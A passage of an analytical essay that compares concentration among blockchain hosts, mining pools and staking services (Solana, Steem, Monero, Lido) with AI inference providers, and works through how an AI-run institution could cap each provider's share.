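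Mastodon, a social network made up of separately run servers, attracted many new users after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) found that the largest quarter of the servers had 96 per cent of the users, which left 4 per cent for the rest. That quarter could include many servers, so the figure doesn't show that any one operator was dominant. Some newcomers changed servers to join people they had followed on Twitter.

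Having to choose a server also puts people off. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) cites Gehl and Zulli's argument that the choice frustrates ordinary users who are used to commercial platforms with a single place to register. A default server removes that obstacle and gives whoever sets it influence over where people end up. In an AI-run institution, the equivalent would be the list of suppliers that comes with the software. If most operators never edit the list, the first supplier on it could provide most of the inference.

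### Cheap professional hosting: blockchain nodes

Ethereum needs many separate computers, called nodes, to keep and check its ledger, and in principle people could run them at home. *Proliferation of the Service-centric Distributed Consensus Model and its Impact on Ethereum*, by Guzman, Trossen and colleagues, mapped about 185,500 running copies of the node software between 2022 and 2023. Ten of the 3,795 hosting networks ran 86.2 per cent of them, and one network ran 21 per cent. A single internet address hosted 1,771 copies.

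Guzman and colleagues attribute this concentration to rewards. An operator who runs more copies of the software has more chances to earn, and a commercial data centre keeps them online around the clock. Their figures count copies rather than deposits, but Ethereum weights votes by deposit, so the ten networks' share of the votes could be higher or lower than 86 per cent.

Solana, another large blockchain, leaves its validators even less choice. Its recommended hardware includes 512 gigabytes of memory, and its bandwidth requirements make it impractical to run a validator at home, according to Helius' *Measuring Solana's Decentralization*. Helius is one of the network's two largest validators and wrote the study partly to rebut critics. It reports that no validator held more than 3.2 per cent of the stake (the deposits that determine voting power), and that at least 19 validators would have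 to act together to stop the network, a Nakamoto coefficient of 19. But two hosting companies, Teraswitch and Latitude.sh, together housed validators with 43.4 per cent of the stake. Solana stops if more than a third of the stake goes offline, so the coefficient for hosting companies was only 2.

### Solana: a host removes its customers

In November 2022 the German hosting company Hetzner blocked all Solana activity on its servers, and more than 1,000 validators went offline. They held 22 per cent of the stake, according to The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*. Hetzner's terms already prohibited cryptocurrency activity, so it could have removed the validators at any time.

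The network kept running because it had lost 22 per cent of its stake, which is less than a third. It would have stopped if another host with 12 per cent had done the same thing that day. Helius reports that most of the affected validators moved to new data centres within days, and nearly all the stake was back within a few weeks.

Hetzner was enforcing its own terms, and nothing suggests that it wanted influence over Solana. The incident did not make hosting less concentrated for long. In Helius' later count, Teraswitch housed 24 per cent of the stake, slightly more than the share Hetzner had removed, and Latitude.sh housed 19 per cent.

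### Steem: exchanges vote with their customers' deposits

Steem is a blockchain that runs a social network. Twenty elected "witnesses" produce its blocks and decide on changes to its software. Anyone who locks up Steem's tokens can vote for up to 30 candidates, and each candidate receives the voter's full weight, which is proportional to the tokens locked up. The bloc of voters with the most tokens can therefore fill all twenty seats. Power was already concentrated before 2020. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) traced the witnesses' blocks back to the voters who had elected them, and found that a few major holders accounted for most of the blocks.

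In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website. He acquired about 30 per cent of Steem's tokens, according to *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024). The witnesses feared a takeover and froze his tokens. On 2 March the exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex locked up more than 42 million of their customers' tokens and used them to vote for Sun's candidates. Sun controlled the whole committee of witnesses within an hour, according to *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (2023).

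About 12 per cent of all possible votes was enough for the exchanges to win every seat, because most holders hadn't voted. The leading witness had the support of about 40 million tokens, or 11 per cent, according to a participant's account in HackerNoon's *Inside Tron's Steem Takeover Attempt and the Birth of the Hive Blockchain*.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called it a de facto bribe attack, meaning that exchanges offer customers convenience and take their votes in return (quoted in The Block's *Tron takeover?*). Huobi and Binance denied being bribed and withdrew their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Some of Steemit's staff resigned, including its lead blockchain developer. Holders who had never voted before joined the contest, which lasted about two weeks, but Sun kept control. His opponents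 then copied the software and the ledger, left out his tokens, and continued on a new blockchain called Hive.

### Monero: a claimed majority

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its members' computers to outside tasks, used them to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy. It sold the Monero and used the proceeds to buy back its own token and pay bonuses. Qubic announced a "51% takeover", and several media outlets repeated the claim.

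Lee and Kim (2025) measured Qubic's share of Monero's blocks in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero hides who receives a block's reward, so they combined records from Monero nodes with data that Monero users had intercepted from Qubic's network. They checked the results against keys that Qubic published after each week. Qubic mined 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks up to mid-October, or 23.4 per cent. Its share rose above half for a few short intervals, but never reached 51 per cent over a whole day or week.

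Qubic did disrupt the network, by a method called selfish mining. A pool that finds a block keeps it secret and starts on the next one, while everyone else wastes effort on a block that is already out of date. When the others catch up, the pool publishes its longer chain and their work is discarded. If the pool has a share *α* of the computing power and loses every tie, its long-run share of accepted blocks in the standard model is

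(4*α*²(1 − *α*)² − *α*³) / (1 − *α* − 2*α*² + *α*³).

The pool's predicted share of blocks equals its share of mining power, *α*, when *α* is one third. Below that level, withholding blocks loses the pool money. A pool with 40 per cent of mining power would get about 48 per cent of the blocks. Qubic averaged 28.3 per cent of mining power in the ten periods when it seemed to be withholding blocks. The formula predicts that it would get 24.6 per cent of the blocks, and it got 25.8 per cent. Lee and Kim estimate that, over those periods and the gaps that followed, Qubic earned 4 per cent fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly.

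Monero's users tried to publish Qubic's hidden blocks early. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and leaving transactions out of the data its members could see, which made Qubic harder to observe. Lee and Kim suggest that Qubic may have had motives beyond mining income, such as publicity. Between 1 August and 17 October, Monero's price fell by 1 per cent and the price of Qubic's token fell by 43 per cent, although prices alone cannot show what the campaign gained or cost.

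### Why have Bitcoin's large pools done so little harm?

AntPool and its assumed partners controlled about 40 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power in 2023 and early 2024. By the formula above, they could have profited from selfish mining if they had acted together. There is no public evidence that they did, and when b10c checked the faulty jobs of 2024 and 2025 for signs of selfish mining, a bug seemed the more likely cause.

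One common explanation is that miners would leave a pool that misbehaved, since they own their machines and can switch pools in minutes by entering a new server address. But two large shifts in the share held by Foundry, a mining pool, were not responses to misconduct. During China's crackdown on mining in 2021, its share rose from 3.4 to 8.8 per cent in about ten weeks, according to The Block's *How China's crackdown has shaken up the bitcoin mining pool market share*. Between mid-May and early October 2026, its share fell from about 32 to 27 per cent in Hashrate Index's weekly counts, though luck can move a weekly figure by a point or two. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* reports that many miners rarely or never leave block templates led by Bitmain. Some may not know they use them, since a miner who moves from AntPool to Poolin may get the same template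 under another name.

Another explanation is that an attack would destroy the attacker's own assets. Bitmain sells machines that are useful for little except mining, so it would lose heavily if people stopped trusting Bitcoin. This fits the record, but Sun owned nearly a third of Steem's tokens and still fought a battle that drove away many of its users. Qubic had little invested in Monero, and its members could use their computers for other work afterwards. Self-interest probably restrains an attacker best when its assets are tied to the network and the attack would be obvious.

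Bitcoin's design also limits how long a pool can delay a transaction by leaving it out of its own blocks. In *Fifteen OFAC-sanctioned transactions missing from blocks*, b10c (2025) found nine F2Pool blocks that had probably left out payments from addresses under US sanctions. F2Pool's founder admitted to such a filter in 2023. Other pools included the payments in the following blocks. If pools with a combined share *s* refuse a transaction, it waits 1/(1 − *s*) blocks on average. At F2Pool's October share, that is about 12 minutes instead of 10. Even if Foundry and AntPool's whole group refused it, the average wait would be about 24 minutes, unless they also rejected other pools' blocks that contained it.

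This last explanation seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or vigilance. It also makes the absence of visible harm weak evidence of the pools' good intentions, since they may have had little to gain from behaving badly.

### Which restraints carry over to AI inference?

Bitcoin can tolerate a few uncooperative pools, but this is only partly true of AI-run institutions and their providers. If one provider refuses to judge a grant application, the institution can use another if it has access to one. But if one provider serves most of a panel, the honest minority cannot correct the panel's decision afterwards, as an honest Bitcoin pool can by adding a transaction that others left out to a later block.

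An attack would also threaten the attacker's own assets less. AI chips can serve other customers if one institution fails, so they are more like the computers Qubic used than Bitmain's machines. A cloud company would risk its reputation with those customers if someone proved that it had tampered with decisions. This is a serious deterrent for a large company but a weaker one for an anonymous reseller, and it depends on someone detecting the tampering. b10c could expose the proxy pools because they send their jobs to anyone who connects, whereas an AI provider's requests and answers are private.

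An institution also takes longer to leave a compute provider than a miner takes to leave a pool, because the miner keeps the same machine and does the same calculation. An institution that rents its machines is closer to the Solana validators, who needed days or weeks to move to new hosts even though they used ordinary servers. If it runs an open-weight model, it can copy the model as Hive's founders copied the ledger, but it still has to find spare chips. If its model is available from only one provider, it must also test whether a replacement decides cases acceptably. The US Department of War allowed itself about seven months to replace Anthropic's models.

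GenLayer's fallback lists make switching almost as quick as in mining, but only if the operator already has accounts with other suppliers and those suppliers have spare capacity. The lists also trigger a switch only after errors or overload, so they don't protect against a provider that alters answers.

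## How would a cap on a provider's share of inference work?

A cap on each provider's share of inference limits in advance how many decisions one provider can refuse, read or alter, which a fallback list does not do.

Capping a provider's share of inference is an idea at an early stage. In *DICOMPUTE*, Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) describe a system that spreads inference over machines belonging to many operators. They warn that a system that always seeks the lowest cost may keep choosing the same few operators. Their suggestion, which they make in a single sentence and have not tested, is to cap the fraction of sensitive traffic that goes to any one operator. They add that this could increase cost and latency (the delay before an answer arrives). They work at XDC Network, a blockchain project that might benefit from distributed inference, though they concede that large central clusters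 remain better for some work.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews three regimes with compute thresholds, all of which cover training but not inference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and Britain's emerging code, which is not law, uses comparable benchmarks.

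European legislators considered caps in a related field, financial firms' dependence on outside IT suppliers. Recital 67 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), as reproduced by Springlex (2022), rejects "rigid caps or strict limitations" because they might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract. It tells financial firms to assess planned contracts thoroughly instead. That objection applies to caps that the state imposes, not to an institution that caps its own suppliers, because the institution is using its own freedom of contract.

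### An institution's cap and a government's cap

An institution can apply a cap in its routing software if it can choose who runs each request. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) made this choice themselves when they tested six open models in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*. They bought access through a service that resells many providers, named the provider for each request, and switched off automatic fallbacks. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests across its top providers to keep the service running, according to documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). An institution can override this default, but if it doesn't, OpenRouter divides up its work.

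The institution also needs to know whether the gateway followed its instructions. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a contract for each request that lists the permitted routes, each with a provider, a model, an account and a server address. The contract states which route the gateway must try first and which failures, such as a timeout, allow it to switch. A record of the actual route then reveals any breach. However, the server's address may not show who owns the machines behind it.

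To cap shares of a whole market, a government would need authority over the providers, some of them abroad, and data on every provider's inference. A provider cannot calculate its market share without its competitors' figures, whereas a developer can check a training threshold by comparing its own training run with a fixed number. A provider could even breach the cap because a competitor closed. If five providers have 20 per cent each and one closes, the other four rise to 25 per cent when they divide its customers evenly. Ansari notes that cloud companies could in principle record inference as well as training, but they would have to handle a very large number of small requests, and monitoring each one would intrude on users' privacy.

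A market-wide cap of 30 per cent would still let an institution buy all its inference from one provider. A cap at every institution is better because it also limits each provider's share of the market. That share is the weighted average of the provider's shares at the individual institutions, so if every institution keeps the provider below 30 per cent of its own inference, the provider stays below 30 per cent of the total. Widespread voluntary caps could therefore limit concentration among these institutions without anyone collecting market-wide data, but they would not limit the rest of a provider's business, such as chatbots for the public.

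### What should the cap count?

A cap can count tokens, computing operations, spending or decisions, and the choice can determine whether a provider complies. Suppose the grant-making foundation receives 90 short applications of 2,000 tokens each and 10 long ones of 50,000. A provider that judges all the short ones makes 90 per cent of the decisions but processes only 180,000 of the 680,000 tokens, or about 26 per cent. It would comply with a 30 per cent cap on tokens but exceed the same cap on decisions.

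Spending is easy to measure from invoices, but it understates the share of cheap providers. A study by He and colleagues found that prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. An institution that split its spending equally between the cheapest and most expensive providers would then send about 90 per cent of its work to the cheapest. Counting operations measures computing work most directly, but a customer cannot do this for a model whose size is secret. An institution worried about capture should probably count decisions, perhaps weighted by the money at stake. If it worries more about shortages, tokens are a better guide to how much capacity it would have to replace.

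A cap's effect also depends on its scope. A cap on sensitive traffic alone, as Kakkad and colleagues suggest, leaves the institution free to buy the rest of its inference cheaply, but it gives power to whoever decides which cases are sensitive. Under a cap on the institution's total inference, a provider with 20 per cent of the total could still judge every application in one field of research. A limit on each panel avoids this and, as the earlier calculations showed, protects much better against an outright majority.

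The Internet Computer, the blockchain whose machines vote in separate groups, uses limits of this kind. Assmann and Burri (2024), in *Advancing Blockchain Scalability*, calculated what they would require. Both work at the DFINITY Foundation, which helps to develop the network. Their program assigns machines to groups so that no group has more than a set number with the same owner, data centre, data-centre company or country. If a fraction *t* of a group's *n* machines can block it and each owner may have at most *L* of them, the number of owners who must act together is at least

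*tn* / *L*, rounded up.

If a third of the machines in a group of 13 can block it, blocking takes at least five owners when each is limited to one machine, and at least three when each is limited to two.

In September 2023 the network had 1,151 machines and planned to use only 751, including a reserve. It would still have needed 46 more for a limit of three, 84 more for a limit of two and 217 more for a limit of one. Many existing machines were too alike to be useful, especially because they were in only 15 countries. The network's voters approved a mixed rule that needed 135 more machines. It allows one machine per owner, data centre and data-centre company in each group, but two or three per country. An institution might likewise have access to plenty of computing capacity but too few independent providers.

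The institution also needs to choose carefully the period over which it measures shares. Under a monthly cap of 30 per cent, a provider could handle every decision for nine days and none for the other 21. A daily cap prevents this but may be impossible to meet. If the foundation decides three applications a day, each is a third of the day's work, so no provider could take even one. Measuring shares over the last 100 decisions does not depend on calendar periods and avoids most of this rounding problem. The problem remains on a small panel, because 30 per cent of five seats is one and a half, so each provider may have only one seat and the panel needs five providers instead of four.

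### Who counts as one provider?

A cap does little good if it limits the wrong party's share. The TX blockchain stopped on 15 July when an outage at an infrastructure company took more than 33.4 per cent of the voting power offline. Polkachu's *Implement Governance-Configurable Validator Voting Power Cap* reproduces a proposal that cites this outage as a reason to cap each validator's votes. But such a cap would not have kept the network running if many small validators had shared one infrastructure company, as they do on Solana.

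For an AI-run institution, the cap should therefore apply to the company that operates the machines, not the one that sends the invoice. Separate limits for data centres and countries could be added, as on the Internet Computer. A limit by country would have helped against the US order of June 2026. Each added limit reduces the number of acceptable combinations, and all the limits depend on accurate information about ownership, which a dishonest provider has reason to hide.

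### How low can the cap be?

The cap has to be below the share that would give a provider control, which depends on the institution's voting rule. It also has to be high enough for the available providers to do all the work. If *N* providers each supply at most a fraction *m*, together they supply at most *Nm*. This must be at least 1, so

*N* ≥ 1/*m*.

A 50 per cent cap requires at least two providers, a 30 per cent cap four and a 10 per cent cap ten. He and colleagues measured between 4 and 11 providers for each combination of model and task. Only one of their six models, Llama 3.3 70B, had ten or more on any task. An institution that wanted a 10 per cent cap would usually have to use several models, which it might want to do anyway to reduce shared errors.

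Some of those providers would not be good enough. In 5 of 18 combinations, the cheapest provider's accuracy was more than five percentage points below the best. One company's version of Llama 3.3 70B did nearly as well as the others on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning. The institution therefore has to test each provider on the kind of decision the institution makes, and repeat the tests. Over the first 13 days, the cheapest acceptable provider changed in 4 of 17 comparable combinations, mainly because providers became available again, limited customers' use or left the market.

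### The cap as a routing rule

Kakkad and colleagues treat routing as an optimisation problem. For each request *i* and machine *j*, the number *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the request goes to that machine and 0 if it doesn't. The router chooses these numbers to minimise

Σ *x*ᵢⱼ (*c*ᵢⱼ + *n*ᵢⱼ + *o*ᵢⱼ + *f*ᵢⱼ + *λ*ᵢ*ℓ*ᵢⱼ), summed over all *i* and *j*.

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the expected cost of running the request, *n*ᵢⱼ the cost of sending it over the network, *o*ᵢⱼ the cost of coordination and accounting, and *f*ᵢⱼ the expected cost of failures and retries. The predicted delay is *ℓ*ᵢⱼ, and *λ*ᵢ converts it into money. The value of *λ*ᵢ is low for a grant application that can wait until tomorrow and high for a bet the market must settle at once.

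The solution must meet three conditions:

Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1, *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *e*ᵢⱼ, Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢ ≤ *K*ⱼ.

The first constraint requires the router to send each request to exactly one machine. In the second, *e*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the machine meets all the requirements for privacy, jurisdiction, model and security, and 0 otherwise, so the router can't use an unsuitable machine however cheap it is. In the third, *r*ᵢ is the estimated computing the request needs and *K*ⱼ is the machine's capacity.

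These conditions do not include a share cap, but one more line adds it. If *J*ₚ is the set of all machines that provider *p* operates and *m* is the maximum share, then for every provider

Σ *x*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢ ≤ *m* Σ *r*ᵢ.

The left side adds up the provider's work over all requests *i* and all machines *j* in *J*ₚ. The right side is the permitted fraction of the work in all requests. Setting every *r*ᵢ to 1 caps the number of answers instead of the amount of computing. If both sums cover only sensitive requests, the formula expresses Kakkad and colleagues' suggestion. It limits the provider's seats on a panel if both sums cover only that panel's votes.

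A router cannot enforce this cap by looking at one request at a time, because a provider's share is measured across many requests. *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that assigns a whole batch of questions at once, sending each to one model while staying within a total budget and a capacity limit for every model. On two benchmarks, the method chose models more accurately and consistently than methods that route each question separately. A share cap is like those capacity limits, except that the number of requests it allows rises and falls with total demand. An institution that must answer requests as they arrive can approximate the batch method by keeping a running count for each provider.

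### What would a cap cost?

Suppose four equally good providers with ample capacity charge 1.00, 1.10, 1.30 and 1.60 per unit of inference. These prices are invented. The institution buys from the cheapest provider up to the cap, then from the next cheapest, and so on. The last column assumes that the foundation spends $10,000 a month without a cap.

| Cap | Provider at 1.00 | Provider at 1.10 | Provider at 1.30 | Provider at 1.60 | Average cost | Monthly bill |
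|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | $10,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.05 | $10,500 |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 1.18 | $11,800 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.25 | $12,500 |

The average cost rises faster as the cap gets tighter. Between 100 and 50 per cent, lowering the cap by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the average cost, because it moves one point of work from the cheapest provider to the second cheapest. Below one third, it moves one point from each of the three cheaper providers to the most expensive, which adds 0.006 + 0.005 + 0.003 = 0.014, or 14 times as much.

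Real prices can differ more than in this example. In He and colleagues' measurements, the most expensive provider charged between 1.5 and 8.8 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model and task. But the cost of a cap also depends on what the institution pays now. The cheapest provider that was reliable and nearly as accurate as the best one charged a median of 50 per cent less than the most expensive. In the invented example, a foundation that currently uses only the provider at 1.60 would save money even under a 25 per cent cap.

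Failures can change how the providers rank on cost. If one charges 1.00 for every attempt but succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, and attempts fail independently, each useful answer costs 1.00 / 0.8 = 1.25 on average. The provider at 1.10 is then cheaper if it rarely fails. The table also leaves out the cost of testing four providers instead of one, which for a small institution could exceed the difference in price.

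Despite the warning about latency, a cap that moves work away from the cheapest provider could speed up the average answer, because more expensive providers tended to be faster in all 21 of He and colleagues' larger comparisons. A cap would still slow down an institution that had been using the fastest provider, or a panel that has to wait for its slowest member.

### What happens when a provider reaches the limit?

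When a provider reaches its cap, the simplest response is for the router to send the next request to another provider, but that provider may offer a different service under the same model name. *Wrong and More Confident* reports that providers on OpenRouter set different limits on the length of an answer. When a request to the reasoning model R1 went to a provider with a low limit, the provider cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning and returned an incomplete answer. The study avoided this by excluding providers with low limits before routing, and an institution with a cap would have to do the same.

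Requests can also wait in a queue until the provider's share falls, which suits grant applications better than a betting market. The rule could instead let the institution or the provider exceed the cap and pay a fine, but the fine has to be larger than the saving. In the example with a 30 per cent cap, the last tenth of the work costs 1.60 per unit at the most expensive provider and 1.00 at the cheapest, so exceeding the cap would be cheaper if the fine were less than 0.60 per unit.

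Gonka, the network that sells inference, has used a financial penalty of this sort since October 2026, but applies it to models rather than providers. Each of three models has a target of about a third of the network's compute. If a model exceeds its target, the network scores the excess at the lowest rate in that model's permitted range, so the machines running it earn less. The exception is MiniMax M2.7, whose lowest and highest rates are the same, so its excess is not penalized. The machines' owners can still run whichever model they like.

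A cap can also limit a provider's votes without limiting how much work it does. *Introduce a Validator Governance Vote Power Cap*, a draft proposal for the Cosmos Hub blockchain, would limit each validator to 5 per cent of total voting power when the network counts yes and no votes. The validator's full power would still count towards the minimum turnout. Gonka has an optional limit on voting power for each model, described in its *Multi-Model PoC*. If the limit is on, any votes delegated to a host beyond that limit are lost.

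Discarding votes raises everyone else's share, and also the share of the provider under the cap. Suppose a provider computes 40 of 100 votes and the cap is 30 per cent. If the institution counts only 30 of them, the total falls to 90 and the provider has a third. If the other providers have *R* votes, the provider may keep at most

*mR* / (1 − *m*)

votes. With *R* = 60 and *m* = 0.3, this is 25.7, so the institution can count only 25 of the 40. Even then, the provider still reads all 40 requests and can hold them up by refusing service. A cap on votes therefore protects against a captured majority but not against surveillance or delay.

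### When a provider fails

With a 30 per cent cap and four providers, the loss of one leaves three that can do at most 90 per cent of the work together, so the other 10 per cent has to wait. If the foundation needs 1,000 answers a day, a three-day outage leaves 300 requests waiting. The institution has to measure shares against all the requests it receives, including those in the queue. If it counted only completed work, three providers could not all stay at or below 30 per cent, and the cap would stop every decision.

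Kakkad and colleagues say that when no eligible machine is left, a router should return a clear failure, queue the request or use an approved substitute, such as a smaller model that the institution has already tested. It should not quietly send the request somewhere the rules forbid. They also insist that tests of a routing rule cover retries, lost machines and emergency fallback, because the rule must hold even when something fails. Their advice is about privacy rules, but it also applies to a cap.

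The institution can avoid most of these situations by having more providers than the minimum. To stay within the cap after losing any one provider, it needs *N* − 1 ≥ 1/*m*, which means five providers for a 30 per cent cap, with enough spare capacity among them to cover the loss. Measuring shares over a longer period also helps. If four providers normally have 25 per cent each and one fails for three days of a 30-day month, the other three each rise to a third for those days but end the month at 25.8 per cent. If those three had normally been at 30 per cent each, they would have ended the month slightly over the cap.

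Backup providers must also be independent of the ones they replace. Gonka's guidance had suggested that hosts delegate their votes to a Genesis Guardian, one of the validators run by the project team. After an incident in July 2026, Gonka told hosts to stop doing this. The Guardians are the network's fallback for checking how much compute each host has, so if they also hold the delegated votes, the main system and the fallback depend on the same hardware and fail together.

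An exemption that lifts the cap in an emergency gives the provider that would gain the extra work a reason to want emergencies, and that provider may be able to cause one. A cloud company that rents machines to smaller providers could switch those machines off. A large provider could also sell below cost until its rivals left the market, and the resulting shortage might keep the exemption in force for years. In both cases, the provider would gain the share that the cap was meant to deny it, and would do so under the institution's own rules. Even a brief exemption may be enough for a provider that cares about one large case, because a decision to pay out money is hard to reverse.

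Emergency powers can also outlast their purpose. According to Gonka, the Guardians' extra votes end only when the network's total power reaches 15 million. The hosts can change that figure by vote, and the Guardians' extra votes count in that vote too. The Guardians could therefore try to prolong their own position by voting to raise the figure, though nothing suggests that they have tried.

An institution that needs an emergency exemption should raise the cap instead of removing it. With four providers, a temporary limit of 34 per cent would let the remaining three do all the work if one failed, while keeping each well below half. The router could require a recorded failure before it applies the higher limit, as in the contracts that let a gateway switch only after a timeout. But a record doesn't show who caused the failure, so the higher limit should also expire after a few days unless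 someone independent of the providers renews it. While the higher limit applies, large or irreversible decisions can wait or go to a human.

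## What happened where share caps were tried?

Bitcoin mining pools, Ethereum staking services, Indian payment apps, US cable companies and US banks have all faced demands to limit how large one company may grow. None of these cases involves AI. Several of the largest companies lost share afterwards, but the limit was seldom the main reason.

### A mining pool's promise

In mid-June 2014 the mining pool GHash.io passed half of Bitcoin's computing power. *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* (Pick, 2014) reports that Bitcoin's price fell by as much as 11 per cent in 12 hours and then recovered, and that nobody observed any suspicious activity. GHash at first refused to shrink, arguing that Bitcoin needed a permanent fix rather than workarounds that would slow down a popular business.

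On 9 July GHash met developers, investors and mining companies in London. The meeting's summary, *51% Discussion (Round Table)* (2014), records their agreement that no existing technical solution could be put in place at the time. GHash therefore volunteered to stay below 39.99 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power and to ask miners to move their machines to other pools if it came close. It invited competitors to make the same promise, and the mining company PeerNova said a pool it was developing would do so, according to CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit*.

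The promise was weak because miners could ignore the request. SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) contrasts it with the plan of another pool, BTC Guild, to raise its fees and stop accepting new miners. The limit was also too high to remove the risk of reversed payments that Friedenbach calculated.

GHash's share had already fallen to 33 per cent by 17 July, when Pick reported the promise. A share estimated from one day's 144 blocks is typically off by about four percentage points, so luck explains some of the 18-point fall, but not all of it. Miners probably left because of the alarm in June, before GHash had agreed to any limit. The promise was never seriously tested, because the pool kept losing share to newer competitors and closed in 2016.

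SiliconANGLE also reports that GHash had made the same promise of a 40 per cent limit earlier in 2014 and broken it in June. The other two accounts don't mention the earlier promise. CoinDesk describes only a June statement in which GHash supported decentralisation and ruled out fraud.

### Lido votes against a limit

The staking service Lido pools its customers' ether, Ethereum's currency, and passes it to professional operators, who deposit it as stake and run the validators. Each customer receives a token that can be traded while the ether stays locked up. In May 2022 Lido had slightly over 30 per cent of all staked ether, and its share had roughly doubled in two months, according to a summary of the debate in Shapovalov's *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?*

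Lido was close to the one-third share that can block Ethereum's decisions. It chooses the outside operators who run its validators, and critics feared that it could pressure them to act together. They proposed capping its share at 15, 22 or 33 per cent. Vitalik Buterin suggested a softer measure, in which any pool above 15 per cent would keep raising its fee until enough customers left.

In June 2022, holders of LDO, the token used to vote on Lido's affairs, voted 99.81 per cent against Lido limiting itself, according to FXStreet's *Ethereum staking services agree to 22% limit of all validators* (2023). Had they voted in favour, a second vote would have settled the details.

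Opponents argued that customers would go to centralised exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken, which they considered more dangerous. The Defiant's *Lido Voters Reject Limiting Growth In Key Move For Eth2* reports that one supporter of a limit replied that Lido could reverse it, and that even if Coinbase caught up, the resulting duopoly would be healthier. The voters also had money at stake. About 100 wallets held 95 per cent of LDO, according to the summary in Shapovalov's thread, and their owners would presumably have lost income if Lido stopped growing. Customers could not yet withdraw staked ether, so Lido had no quick way to get below a limit of 15 or 22 per cent.

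### Lido's smaller rivals promise to stop at 22 per cent

Several competitors did promise to limit themselves, although they were far below the limits they chose. Rocket Pool had less than 2 per cent of staked ether when its members approved a policy in February 2023. Under the policy, set out in *RPIP-17* (Valdorff, 2022), Rocket Pool would discourage new deposits once it reached 16 per cent and refuse them at 22 per cent, if it judged at least two thirds of all staking to be healthy for Ethereum. One suggestion was to charge a 3 per cent fee at 16 per cent and raise it by two points for each further percentage point of share, so a customer would pay 11 per cent when Rocket Pool had 20 per cent of the stake.

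The two limits would rise to 22 and 33 per cent if at least half of all staking were unhealthy. Valdorff classed both Lido and Coinbase as unhealthy. Rocket Pool could then grow further, on the theory that it would displace something worse. The whole policy is worded as what Rocket Pool "should" do, not as a requirement.

The figure of 22 per cent comes from Ethereum's two-thirds voting rule. Three providers of that size together hold 66 per cent, just short of the share needed to finalise an entry by themselves. Diva Staking's *[DIP-05] Self-limiting Diva*, a proposal from another small competitor, adds that the network can lose one provider with 22 per cent and carry on.

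About 19 months after Lido's vote, Eridian, whom Lido pays through a grant, pointed out in *Why doesn't Lido self-limit?* that none of the competitors had written their promises into code. Eridian also noted that only Lido had considered a limit that would have required immediate action. A provider with a 2 per cent share can promise to stop at 22 per cent much more easily than one that already has 30 per cent.

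### Lido shrinks without a cap

Lido's share stayed around 32 per cent until early 2024 and then fell by about a third.

| Date | Lido's share of staked ether | Ether staked through Lido |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 32.5% | 4.1 million |
| Early 2024 | about 32% | 9.2 million |
| End of 2024 | more than 28% | 9.6 million |
| End of 2025 | just over 24% | 8.8 million |
| June 2026 | 21.2% | 9.1 million |

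The first row comes from Four Pillars (2026), a research firm, the second from Eridian, and the next two from CryptoPotato's *Lido Posts 23% Revenue Drop in 2025, Plans LDO Buyback* (2026). The last comes from Lido's *GOOSE-2026 & EGGs-2026 H1 Report* (2026), whose figures include ether waiting to be staked. Four Pillars gives slightly lower figures for the same month, 20.7 per cent and 8.6 million.

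Four Pillars attributes the decline in Lido's share to the growth of the whole market rather than to departing customers. That is right for the full period, in which Lido's ether more than doubled, but the amount fell by 8.5 per cent in 2025. According to CryptoPotato, Lido says the fall that year happened because customers moved to exchanges, low-risk services for institutions, and competitors that subsidised returns with their own tokens.

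In the first half of 2026, total staked ether rose from 36.3 to 43.1 million, and Lido received only 5.7 per cent of the increase. Bitmine, a company that holds ether as an investment, gained the most, with its share rising by ten percentage points to 11.5 per cent. The Block's *Ethereum staking hits record as yields fall and Solana activity grows* (2026) reports a net inflow of just under 2 million ether in the third quarter. If none of that went to Lido and no ether was withdrawn from it, Lido's share would have been about 20 per cent at the end of September.

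The exchanges have not taken over in the way Lido's voters feared, but because those voters rejected a limit, nobody knows what the exchanges would have done under one. Coinbase had 10.9 per cent in June 2026 and Binance 7.9, both down since January. Lido's share has fallen too, but Lido and Bitmine together still have 32.7 per cent, just short of the third needed to block a decision. The asset manager Grayscale has another 3.1 per cent, which it stakes through Coinbase. If that is counted as Coinbase's, Lido and Coinbase together have 35.2 per cent, enough to block a decision if Lido's operators act together.

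### Cardano limits the reward instead of the share

Cardano is another blockchain that gives votes to people who stake its coins. Since July 2020, it has let staking pools grow to any size, but a pool's rewards stop increasing once it reaches a set size. Its designers chose this rule before any established pools existed to object.

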